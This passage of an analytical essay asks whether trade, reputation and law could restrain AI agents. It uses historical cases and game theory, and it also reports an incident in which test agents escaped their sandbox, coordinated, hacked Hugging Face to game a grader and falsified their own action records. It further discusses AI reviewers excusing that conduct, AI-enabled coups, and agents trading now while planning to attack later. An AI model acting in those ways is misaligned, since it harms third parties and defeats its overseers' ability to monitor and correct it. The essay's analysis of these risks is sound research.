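The fairs also show how a ruler can give up his reputation for a large gain. The counts protected foreign merchants because the fairs brought in revenue every year. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, and in January 1297, during a war with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. The tax yield of the five best-documented fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99. But the town of Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres in 1297, about five times the drop in yearly revenue. The crown did not receive all of that money, and it also wanted to control Flanders, but a king at war could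 easily have thought the seizure worth the lost trade.

### Neighbours in Shasta County

People can also rely on reputation to keep order where the state is effective. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied ranchers and other landowners in Shasta County, California, for his book *Order without Law* (1991). Cattle there often strayed onto neighbours' land, and the owner's legal liability depended on where in the county they strayed. Ellickson found that residents largely ignored these rules and often misunderstood them. Almost everyone thought a good neighbour controlled his animals and made up for any damage they did.

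Neighbours kept rough mental accounts of favours and injuries, and they let small debts run because they expected to live beside each other for years. When an owner was careless with his animals, they first complained to him, then gossiped about him, and in bad cases threatened or harmed the animals. They rarely sued. The system worked less well on a large rancher who cared little about local opinion, and some of his neighbours asked the county to change the law.

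These disputes were mostly over small sums, and everyone involved knew that police and courts would deal with serious violence. Shasta County is therefore better evidence about how people settle minor conflicts than about whether reputation could prevent robbery or conquest.

### Trading with stronger bandits

A boycott is useless against someone who can take what he wants from the people who refuse to trade with him. In *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson notes that a boycott can work if the strong party stays in one place and the weak can move, as when merchants avoid a predatory ruler's city. He studied the opposite situation in what is now Angola and the lands to its east. In the late nineteenth century, caravans of armed middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. The villagers who supplied these goods had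 few guns and could not easily leave.

Suppose a caravan can earn 10 by staying at home, 20 by trading with a village that has full stores, or 30 by robbing it. The caravan will rob the village. If the villagers keep only what they need to live, robbing them brings in 5, so the caravan stays at home. The village is safe, but both sides lose the trade.

Leeson argues that credit solved this problem. The caravan handed over cloth, tobacco and alcohol in advance, and the villagers soon used them up. They gathered the ivory or rubber only after that, and the caravan collected it on a later visit, so there was never much to steal. If the goods are worth 20 when the caravan returns, any caravan with a discount factor above 0.5 will prefer lending to staying at home. A caravan that had lent to a village also had reason to protect it from other caravans.

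The method did not work for wealth that villagers could not leave in the forest, especially cattle and people. If robbery brings in 15 even when the stores are bare, every caravan with a discount factor below 0.75 will rob. Chiefs partly made up for this by charging caravans a fee before they could trade. Leeson calls this fee tribute, though the weaker side collected it. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the trade at 18 and robbery at 15, so it would pay up to 3. The fees helped cover losses to less patient caravans, which paid nothing and took what they wanted.

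Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers. The travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when caravan traders mainly wanted slaves, and often mention it later, when the traders wanted ivory, rubber and wax. That timing fits his theory, but traders might also have paid in advance because gathering these goods took months. Credit did not end violence. When one chief could not repay a trader, the trader took ten of the chief's men and ten goats.

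Leeson says his explanation does not rely on reputation. The caravans kept the peace because the villagers could produce more later than anyone could steal now. This incentive protected the villagers only as long as the caravans needed them to gather goods, much as Hindu traders needed the Muslims' network in Jha's ports.

### What makes reputation work

These cases suggest four conditions for reputation to keep people honest:

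- Traders need lasting identities. When Abun was in disgrace, he signed a letter with the name of his North African birthplace, which reminded readers that he was a Maghribi. Some people in west central Africa often changed their names, which would have made a violent trader harder to trace.
- News of misconduct has to reach people who can act on it. The merchant whose court appeals had failed threatened to publicise the agent's conduct in Jerusalem, where almost every Jewish community had representatives.
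- The victim or the community must be able to refuse future trade, and the refusal must hurt. Villagers could refuse to deal with a caravan, but they could not stop it from robbing them.
- The gains from cheating must be small beside the future profit at risk. A merchant can help to keep them small by trusting a new agent with only a modest cargo at first.

None of these conditions requires sympathy, so in principle they could hold for machines. They are harder to meet when an agent can make many copies of itself or take everything at once.

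### Insiders and outsiders

A network may protect only its members. Greif's theory explains why members can exclude even honest outsiders. An outsider does not expect other members to hire him later, so he has less to lose by cheating, and members would rather hire one another. The Maghribis thought trade with the Christian world was the most profitable, yet they did not use the Jewish traders of Italy as agents there.

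Outsiders can sometimes earn trust by making a demanding commitment first. Leeson (2008) argues in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* that group punishment breaks down in large and varied populations, but that strangers in precolonial Africa could still trade by signalling that they meant to cooperate. Adopting a community's customs or religion, for example, is hardly worth the trouble for someone who plans to cheat once and leave.

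Reputation gives less protection to people the network does not want as partners. Members shun someone who cheats a member because he may cheat them next, but someone known to rob only outsiders may be no more dangerous to members than before. Ellickson's work on nineteenth-century whalers gives an extreme example. Crews had widely accepted rules about who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. The rules prevented many fights between ships but did nothing to limit the killing of whales.

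Outsiders do better when someone who controls valuable trade takes their side. In the early 1240s, men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed other Italian merchants on their way to Champagne. The count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from his fairs unless the victims received compensation. Piacenza's merchants wanted to keep trading there, so the threat gave the honest ones a reason to restrain the robbers.

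## What AI agents would gain by trading with humans

The count of Champagne could put pressure on Piacenza's merchants because they wanted to keep trading at his fairs. Humans could restrain AI agents this way only if the agents wanted something they couldn't get more easily without humans. Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed argument that AI agents would want such things. They want the law to let AI agents make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can.

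### From attack to exchange

Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, a company has reason to replace even a partly misaligned AI, and the AI has reason to resist. They point out that the company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown while everyone shares the risk. Police and governments would take the company's side, so an AI that fought back would have reason to fight them too.

Their model treats all humans as one player and all AI agents as another. Each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and an AI attack is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, with the AI agents' payoff first:

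| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI agents attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI agents ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A lone attacker gets everything that survives the attack, but if both sides attack, they destroy much more. As in the original game, both sides defect, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither had attacked.

A law that protected AI agents only from the worst treatment, such as needless deletion, might not help. In one version of the model, such a law raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers humans' payoff from exploiting it from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then obeys, because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and humans exploit it, because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. But if humans grew kinder and left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking. The arrangement also depends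 on the exact payoffs. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000.

Contracts work better in the model because they create value instead of transferring it. An ordinary sale is a small prisoner's dilemma if nobody enforces it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a court makes whoever breaks the deal compensate the other side. Each side then gets a payoff of 2 if either breaks the deal and 3 if both keep it, so both keep it. Humans and AI agents couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine, and repeat them.

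Each round of trade brings each side a payoff of 3. Attacking a side that wants to trade still brings 5,000, but it ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that cooperation has become the better strategy.

The exact numbers are meant only to illustrate that many small gains can add up to more than one large one. That is true, but the result depends on more patience and trust than the presentation suggests.

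### Patience

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that trade needs more rounds to catch up. But for many agents, trade would never catch up. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994.

| Discount factor per round | Value of endless trade | Rounds until trade is worth more than 5,000 |
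|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |

This condition is harder to meet when rounds last longer. An agent can discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade if a round lasts a day, but by no more than 0.06 per cent a year if a round lasts a year. Even a perfectly patient agent would attack if it thought the chance of trade ending for good was more than about 1 in 1,667 each round.

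The model also assumes that an attacker loses whatever it earned earlier, so its total is 5,000 whether it attacks in the first round or the thousandth. An agent that could keep its earlier profits would compare the 5,000 only with future trade, so at any point it would gain more by trading only if it expected at least 1,667 more rounds.

Salib and Goldstein's three-round example in the appendix depends on this assumption. Trade is worth 4 a round and a lone attack is worth 10. After two rounds of trade an agent has 8, and a third would bring it to 12. If it could attack and keep the 8, it would have 18. The agent keeps trading to the end only because the example counts the attack as 10 in total.

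In reality, humans and AI agents might make billions of contracts, which could be worth far more than the model's payoff of 3 a round. But the gain from attacking would be everything humans own. The model can't show which is larger, because Salib and Goldstein chose both payoffs.

### Mistrust

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even if trade is worth more than attack, both sides attacking remains an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An agent that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade.

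Suppose lasting cooperation is worth V to each side, and an agent thinks there is a chance p that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth pV. Attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000 + 4,000p. Cooperation is better when

p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

| Value of cooperation (V) | Chance of cooperation that the agent must expect |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 16.7% |

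At 1,667 rounds' worth of trade, cooperation has only just overtaken attack, so an agent should cooperate only if it is almost certain that the other side will. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is also "risk dominant", which here means that it is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate. With these payoffs, that requires V above 6,000, or more than 2,000 rounds without discounting. In their three-round example, attack and cooperation are exactly tied by this test.

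When V is as large as 10,000, an agent can be quite suspicious and still do better by cooperating, which solves most of the problem. So the argument depends mainly on how much humans could offer, and for how long.

### The lawyer and the accountant

The usual argument is that AI agents could gain by trading with humans even if the agents did every job better, because of comparative advantage. Comparative advantage depends on what each party gives up to do a task, not on who does it best.

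Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost legal fees, so she hires Betty and is $200 better off.

Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited, but an AI lawyer could copy itself. If a copy cost $50 an hour to run, it could do the return in half an hour for $25, and Betty would have to charge less than that for an hour's work. Comparative advantage still holds, and Betty may still find something worth selling, but it doesn't guarantee her a price she can live on.

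The economist Noah Smith answered this objection in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024). Copies need computer chips, which may stay scarce. If another lawyer's client would pay $1,000 for the hour of computing that Alice's copy uses, the tax return again costs her $500, and Betty can charge $300. Salib and Goldstein adopt this argument and add that more capable AI agents would give up more by doing menial work, so they would often gain more by hiring humans for it.

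That last step holds only if the AI improves faster at its best work than at the work humans do. Suppose an AI needs 10 hours of computing to do what a human does in one hour, and each hour of computing can earn $2 elsewhere. Then nobody will pay the human more than $20 for that hour.

| Change in the AI | Computing needed to replace an hour of human work | What an hour of computing can earn elsewhere | Most the human can charge |
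|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | $2 | $20 |
| 100 times better at everything | 0.1 hours | $200 | $20 |
| 100 times better at its best work only | 10 hours | $200 | $2,000 |
| 100 times better at the human's job, 10 times at its best work | 0.1 hours | $20 | $2 |

The table assumes that prices don't fall as output rises, but it shows that general progress needn't raise wages at all. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law might bar AI agents from improving at jobs where humans still have the advantage. They accept that humans would then lose the benefit of better machines in those jobs.

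### Chips and energy

The argument also requires the AI to be short of something that humans don't use up. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it will hire people to maintain its servers, because that frees computing time for finding primes, and it can pay them in energy or vaccines. If it is short of energy, it will do the maintenance itself, because people use energy too and do less with it. They write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

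They suggest that a powerful AI might invent fusion reactors and end its energy shortage, leaving chips as the limit. But factories can make more chips, though not more land or sunlight, so a chip shortage could be temporary. Smith also saw the danger, and proposed that governments could limit how much energy AI may use, which would protect people if someone could enforce the limit.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* concerns this kind of shortage. He compares humans paying for their sunlight to trying to get Arnault's $77 by selling him an Oreo. Arnault would have to value the Oreo at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have a cheaper source for almost anything humans could make.

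He accepts comparative advantage and works through an example with two imaginary countries that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. One of them, Freedonia, is faster at making both.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time, with Freedonia saving one hour in 26. But the calculation assumes that both populations survive and keep their land. If Sylvania's land would save Freedonia three hours and fighting a war would take one, Freedonia would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

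### What a human has to earn

A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to MIRI's essay. If crops turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food and solar panels turn 20 per cent into electricity, the land that feeds one person could instead supply 2,000 watts, 20 times the power her body uses. An AI short of energy would feed a worker only if her work were worth more than what it could do with those 2,000 watts. Her clothes, housing and children would require still more energy. Her work would also have to remain worth more than the alternative as machines became more efficient.

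Yudkowsky compares humans to horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars arrived. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, and someone would presumably have hired it at some price, but that price often didn't cover its hay.

The comparison between people and horses is limited because horses owned nothing and couldn't sue anyone. A person whose labour is worthless can live on rent, savings or public support, as many pensioners do. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that work alone will protect people, but it doesn't show that people who still own farms will starve.

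Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that people have much more to sell than a biscuit, and that Yudkowsky's essay hadn't shown they would have nothing of substantial value to offer AI agents. He also argued that an AI would gain little by killing people for their atoms, because other raw materials are abundant and nearly as good. He is right about the atoms, but the essay is about sunlight, which people need to live, and farmland raises the same problem. Neither writer has shown much about what people could sell. Yudkowsky is right that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living, but as Barnett says, that doesn't show they will fail to earn one.

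### Wages when labour can be copied

Salib and Goldstein cite a 2025 review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek for the consensus that labour and capital are complements, so more machines make workers more valuable. They also mention that when some industries become very efficient, spending shifts towards those that don't. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy as they became more productive in the twentieth century, and the same effect could increase human work's share.

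But the evidence for both effects comes from machines that still needed people. A tractor makes a driver more productive only if it needs a driver. Trammell himself argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that capital would stop raising wages once AI and robots could fully replace workers, and that nearly all income could then go to the owners of capital.

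Pascual Restrepo, who studied the Mounties' forts, modelled such an economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), assuming that computing power could do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows in his model, machines take over every job that growth depends on, though some less essential work may be left to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

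Workers' share of income can fall even if their wages don't. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If it grows to 10,000 and still pays 60, workers can buy as much as before, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent. That might be tolerable for the workers, but it is a serious problem for peace with AI agents, because whoever controls the rest of the economy would hardly notice the loss of the workers' labour.

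Barnett went further in *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level* (2025), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, where he argued that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee workers a living wage. If AI workers multiply much faster than land and other scarce inputs, each additional worker adds less, and human wages can fall along with those of AI workers. Better technology could offset this, and people could still live on other income. His case for peaceful trade therefore has to depend on AI agents respecting what humans own, rather than on human labour remaining valuable.

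All of this work relies on models of economies that don't exist yet, and small changes in what machines can't do would change the results. In all the models, however, human wages are safest while some valuable work needs people, and none of them gives a reason to think such work will always exist.

### What humans could sell

In Jha's study of the Indian ports, trade protected a minority only while its neighbours could neither copy nor seize what it offered. AI agents could copy or seize most of what humans could offer them.

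| What humans could offer | Could AI agents copy it? | Could they seize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and mental work | Yes, once machines can do it | Partly, by forcing people to work |
| Land, minerals and sunlight | No | Yes |
| Chips and power stations | Yes, in time | Yes, if they survive the fighting |
| Scientific knowledge and data | Yes | Yes, by stealing a copy |
| Work valued because a human did it | No | Only if forced work is as good |

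Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands, but the peace may not last even that long. Suppose humans value a field at 100 and an AI values it at 150. If the AI buys the field for 125, it gains 25. With the odds and costs of the earlier break-even example, seizing the field is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 150 − 20 = 64, so the AI seizes it. If a fight would destroy 80 per cent of the field's value instead of 30, seizing it would be worth only 4, and the AI would buy.

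For this reason Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could prepare to destroy what an attacker wants. Their example is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose. Losing those chips would hurt AI agents badly and humans much less, since most ordinary computing uses simpler chips. Such a system would protect humans by making war more harmful to AI agents, even if humans had nothing to sell them.

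Owning a lot can also make humans a better target. Suppose their land and machines bring in 300 a year, while AI agents gain 5 a year from human labour. At 5 per cent interest, the assets are worth 6,000 and the trade in labour 100. With the same odds and damage, an attack would bring in 3,360 before its costs. Losing the trade would offset only 100 of that, so the costs would have to exceed 3,260 to deter an attack. Trading minorities in Jha's account faced a similar danger when they were rich and their neighbours could do without them.

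Human labour could remain useful for longer than many people expect. Salib and Goldstein note that robots may be worse than human hands at some delicate tasks, and that AI developers may struggle to find training data for others. They also speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might come to want some work done by humans for its own sake, much as people pay more for a handmade rug. No competitor could supply such work, but this preference would protect people only if the AI also cared whether they worked willingly.

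Most of these advantages would probably be temporary, and an agent could plan for their end. In the original break-even example, endless trade at 4 a year was worth 80 and an attack was worth 36. If the agent expects human work to lose all its value after ten years, the trade is worth only about 31. Its best plan would then be to trade for the ten years and attack afterwards, which is worth about 53 today. Until the attack, it would behave exactly like an agent that meant to trade forever.

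## Who would enforce the law on AI agents

An agent that planned to trade for ten years and then attack might still hold back if it expected punishment. Barnett counts legal penalties among the costs of violence, and the argument for the state, from Hobbes to Olson, is that a strong enough ruler can make robbery unprofitable. To do that, a state needs:

- more force than any group of offenders is likely to assemble
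- ways to find out who committed an offence
- penalties that offenders want to avoid
- police and soldiers who carry out its orders

The companies that build AI agents currently do most of the policing. They can monitor the agents, retrain them and switch them off. In July 2026 this policing failed at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions, exchanged messages on a board they had set up, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that no human had directed them to do this.

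OpenAI let METR, a research group that tests AI systems, study the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents wanted a better test score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed a grader would reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not have the check they feared, so the attack gained them nothing.

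Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

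The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, has also had agents escape their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

The agents at OpenAI owned nothing, could not make a contract and had nothing to offer Hugging Face in exchange for its data. They also had no safe way to give up on an impossible task. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for reporting such tasks. The case is therefore weak evidence of how an agent with property and legal rights would behave, but it does show that agents may knowingly break rules for a tiny reward if they lose nothing by it.

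### Overpowering and catching AI agents

Humans could still stop the agents in July. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and OpenAI later shut down the tests. METR had assessed agents inside four leading AI companies that February and March. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of that assessment, the agents could plausibly have started small operations outside the companies' control, but could not have made them robust against attempts to shut them down. More capable models have appeared since.

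Police also benefit when criminals fail to work together. Some members of human gangs leave the risks to others or inform on their friends. In July, hundreds of agents organised themselves within days, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of time or had already spoiled their chances, and argued that these had nothing to lose by helping. The agents were far from perfectly disciplined and sometimes overwrote each other's work, but they did little of the free-riding that weakens human armies.

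Lawbreaking ought to be easier to detect in AI agents than in people, because a company can record everything an agent does and read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and the system was not running on these tests.

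The people in charge also missed several chances to act. OpenAI's August technical report says that an alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' message board, but the staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming testing on 7 July. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. Better tools would not have helped much if staff had again let the agents continue.

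Agents can also tamper with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small trials of the technique, but could not rule out having missed larger ones. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than human investigators, and they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. An agent trying to deceive the police would presumably be more careful.

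Because agents work fast, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Eventually it wants the most serious alerts to shut agents down automatically.

### Penalties an agent would mind

An AI agent has no body to imprison, but deleting it or taking away its computing power could stop it from achieving its goal. Barnett gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Deactivation would be bad for it because it could no longer make any.

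Copying weakens this threat. If a thousand copies share a goal, each may care little about its own deletion if the others carry on. The penalty then has to reach all of them, which is easy while they run on one company's computers but hard once they have spread. OpenAI withdrew the model behind most of the attack and, according to a statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it. But many of the agents that took part had stopped running on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, so the penalty came too late to affect them. One commenter worried that such harsh treatment would teach later AIs not to get caught.

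How much a penalty deters also depends on what the offender has to lose. Suppose an agent's future is worth W to it, an offence would add G, and an agent that gets caught loses everything. If the chance of getting caught is q, the offence is worth (1 − q)(W + G), and obeying the law is worth W. The agent does better to obey when

q > G / (W + G)

| What the agent has to lose | Offence worth 10 | Offence worth 100 | Offence worth 10,000 |
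|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |

Each percentage is the lowest chance of getting caught that would deter the offence. An agent that expects its company to replace it next month falls in the top row, and almost no police force could deter it. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal duties alone would have little effect because AI agents already expect to be shut down. They want the law to grant agents private rights first and impose duties afterwards. A court could then fine an agent that broke the law, or take away its right to make contracts.

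The comparison of AI agents with companies is less helpful here, because a company can act only through people, and the state can send those people to prison.

Rights are least effective at deterring the largest crimes. In the right-hand column, even an agent with 1,000 to lose is deterred only by a 91 per cent chance of getting caught. The same rights that give it something to lose would also let it accumulate money and allies. One of Barnett's critics expects misaligned agents to obey the law while they accumulate both, until they can break it without consequences.

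Another critic imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Under the formula, deterring it would take a chance of more than 50 per cent, so the AI goes ahead. People would pay it not to, but it can't ask for the money without revealing its plan, and if they paid, it could demand more. Barnett replied that in the near term such an AI would face a violent human reaction, and that later it would have less reason to care what humans did. His first point amounts to a higher chance of punishment. His second leaves out the possibility that humans own things the AI wants.

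Another approach, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is for developers to design AI agents to obey human laws. This could restrain even an agent that had nothing to lose or that nobody could punish, but only if the training worked, and in July agents carried on after writing that their actions were probably unauthorised.

Better instructions and controls seem to help. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during the same test can fall by more than a factor of 100 with the setup and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But if a hundredfold drop took the rate from 1 run in 10 to 1 in 1,000, a million runs would still produce a thousand break-ins.

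### Enforcers who can refuse

If agents act too fast for human police, other AI systems will have to do much of the policing. That creates a new problem, because rulers have always depended on people who could refuse their orders, and AI systems might not refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained their leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. An elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days.

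Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all 1,000 keep quiet is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent. If 1,000 copies of one AI model replace the officers, and all respond in the same way, the chance that the plot stays secret is 99.5 per cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warned that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would need fewer people to cooperate. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later bought. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

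The plotters might not keep the power they gained. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use humans to control those systems. Misaligned systems could take power for themselves.

Training AI enforcers to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the old protection. All 1,000 copies would then refuse together, which no one could expect of human soldiers. But a machine that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one, such as an order to shut down other AIs. The state would have to trust the machine's judgement about which orders were legal, and someone would have to check that nobody had tampered with it.

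METR encountered a mild form of this problem in its investigation. It had more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so it delegated much of the reading to an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion, METR describes an AI reviewer that failed to make clear that one agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer accepted the other offenders' approval of that conduct on the message board as an excuse, and thought the first reviewer might have been too severe. METR found no evidence that either reviewer was lying.

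The companies need supervision too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it, but the public would have little confidence in police who investigated suspects on these terms.

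### Law among AI agents

Barnett expects AI agents to support the law for selfish reasons. Agents with different goals still need to trade and settle disputes, and he thinks nearly all of them would benefit from stable property rights. If they were much more productive than humans, they could become far richer by selling their work, without the losses and risks of a revolt. He also doubts that AIs would unite against humanity.

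He compares future humans to people over 80, most of whom no longer work but still have savings and pensions. Younger people could take this wealth, but they would then have reason to fear for their own. AI agents might think the same way, because newer models will eventually make each of them obsolete too.

The comparison helps explain how people can be safe after their labour has lost its value. But young people expect to grow old, while no AI expects to become human, so AI agents could adopt a rule that protected every AI, old or new, and left humans out. One of Barnett's critics suggested that AIs could agree to disempower humans and share the resources among themselves.

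Societies have often given insiders secure property rights and outsiders much weaker ones. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native American tribes could occupy their land but not sell it to private buyers. The decision denied the tribes full ownership, which protected settlers who had bought land from the government.

Barnett also argues that AI agents would have no reason to attack weak humans, who would be as little threat to them as hunter-gatherers are to other people today. But farmers and states took most of the hunter-gatherers' land without needing to fear them.

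In July the OpenAI agents followed rules among themselves while breaking into an outsider's systems. They could put shared work on hold or veto each other's plans. When a file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer, another agent considered how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The first agent later thanked it. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign their messages so that others could verify the sender. METR also found agents trading favours, such as two that agreed to look after each other's files.

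These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. The agents also ran on only a few models and had much the same goals, so they are weak evidence about what AIs with conflicting goals would do. But they show that agents can develop rules for dealing with each other that don't protect the people they harm.

The strength of Barnett's argument about precedent depends on what share of wealth humans still own. The formula for deterrence applies here too, with W as the AI agents' wealth, G as the humans' wealth, and q as the added risk that the agents will later lose everything in the same way. If humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, the agents should expect to lose by robbing them if doing so raises that risk by more than 1 percentage point. If humans own 60 per cent, the risk has to rise by more than 60 percentage points. Fear of precedent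 would therefore protect humans best once they owned very little, and least if AI agents could already overpower the police while humans still owned most of the land, factories and power stations.

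## Whether agreements hold when one side grows stronger

Humans might try to settle with AI agents early, while they could still switch the agents off. The settlement would then have to hold as the agents grew stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such agreements often fail even when both sides would prefer them to war.

### Three reasons to fight

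War wastes resources, so there is almost always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon found three things that could stop rational leaders from making one.

One obstacle to agreement is private information. Suppose two sides dispute assets worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and each believes it would win 65 per cent of the time. Each expects 55 from fighting, so together they demand at least 110, and no division of the 100 satisfies both. Sharing information may not resolve the disagreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the Japanese knew the strength of their own army and of Russia's forces in the region much better than the Russians did. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan easier to defeat.

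Another reason states may fight rather than bargain is that some goods are indivisible. Two princes can't each have the whole throne of Spain. Fearon thought this the least convincing reason, because the side that gives way can usually get something else in return. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that it isn't a separate reason. If one side had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for the throne, the two could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses of a war. The difficulty is that the loser might fight anyway.

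That difficulty is a commitment problem, the remaining reason on the list. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting every day doesn't help, because whoever shoots first kills the other and faces no retaliation. In Salib and Goldstein's contract game, repeated trade does keep the peace, but only because trading with a partner eventually becomes worth more than killing them.

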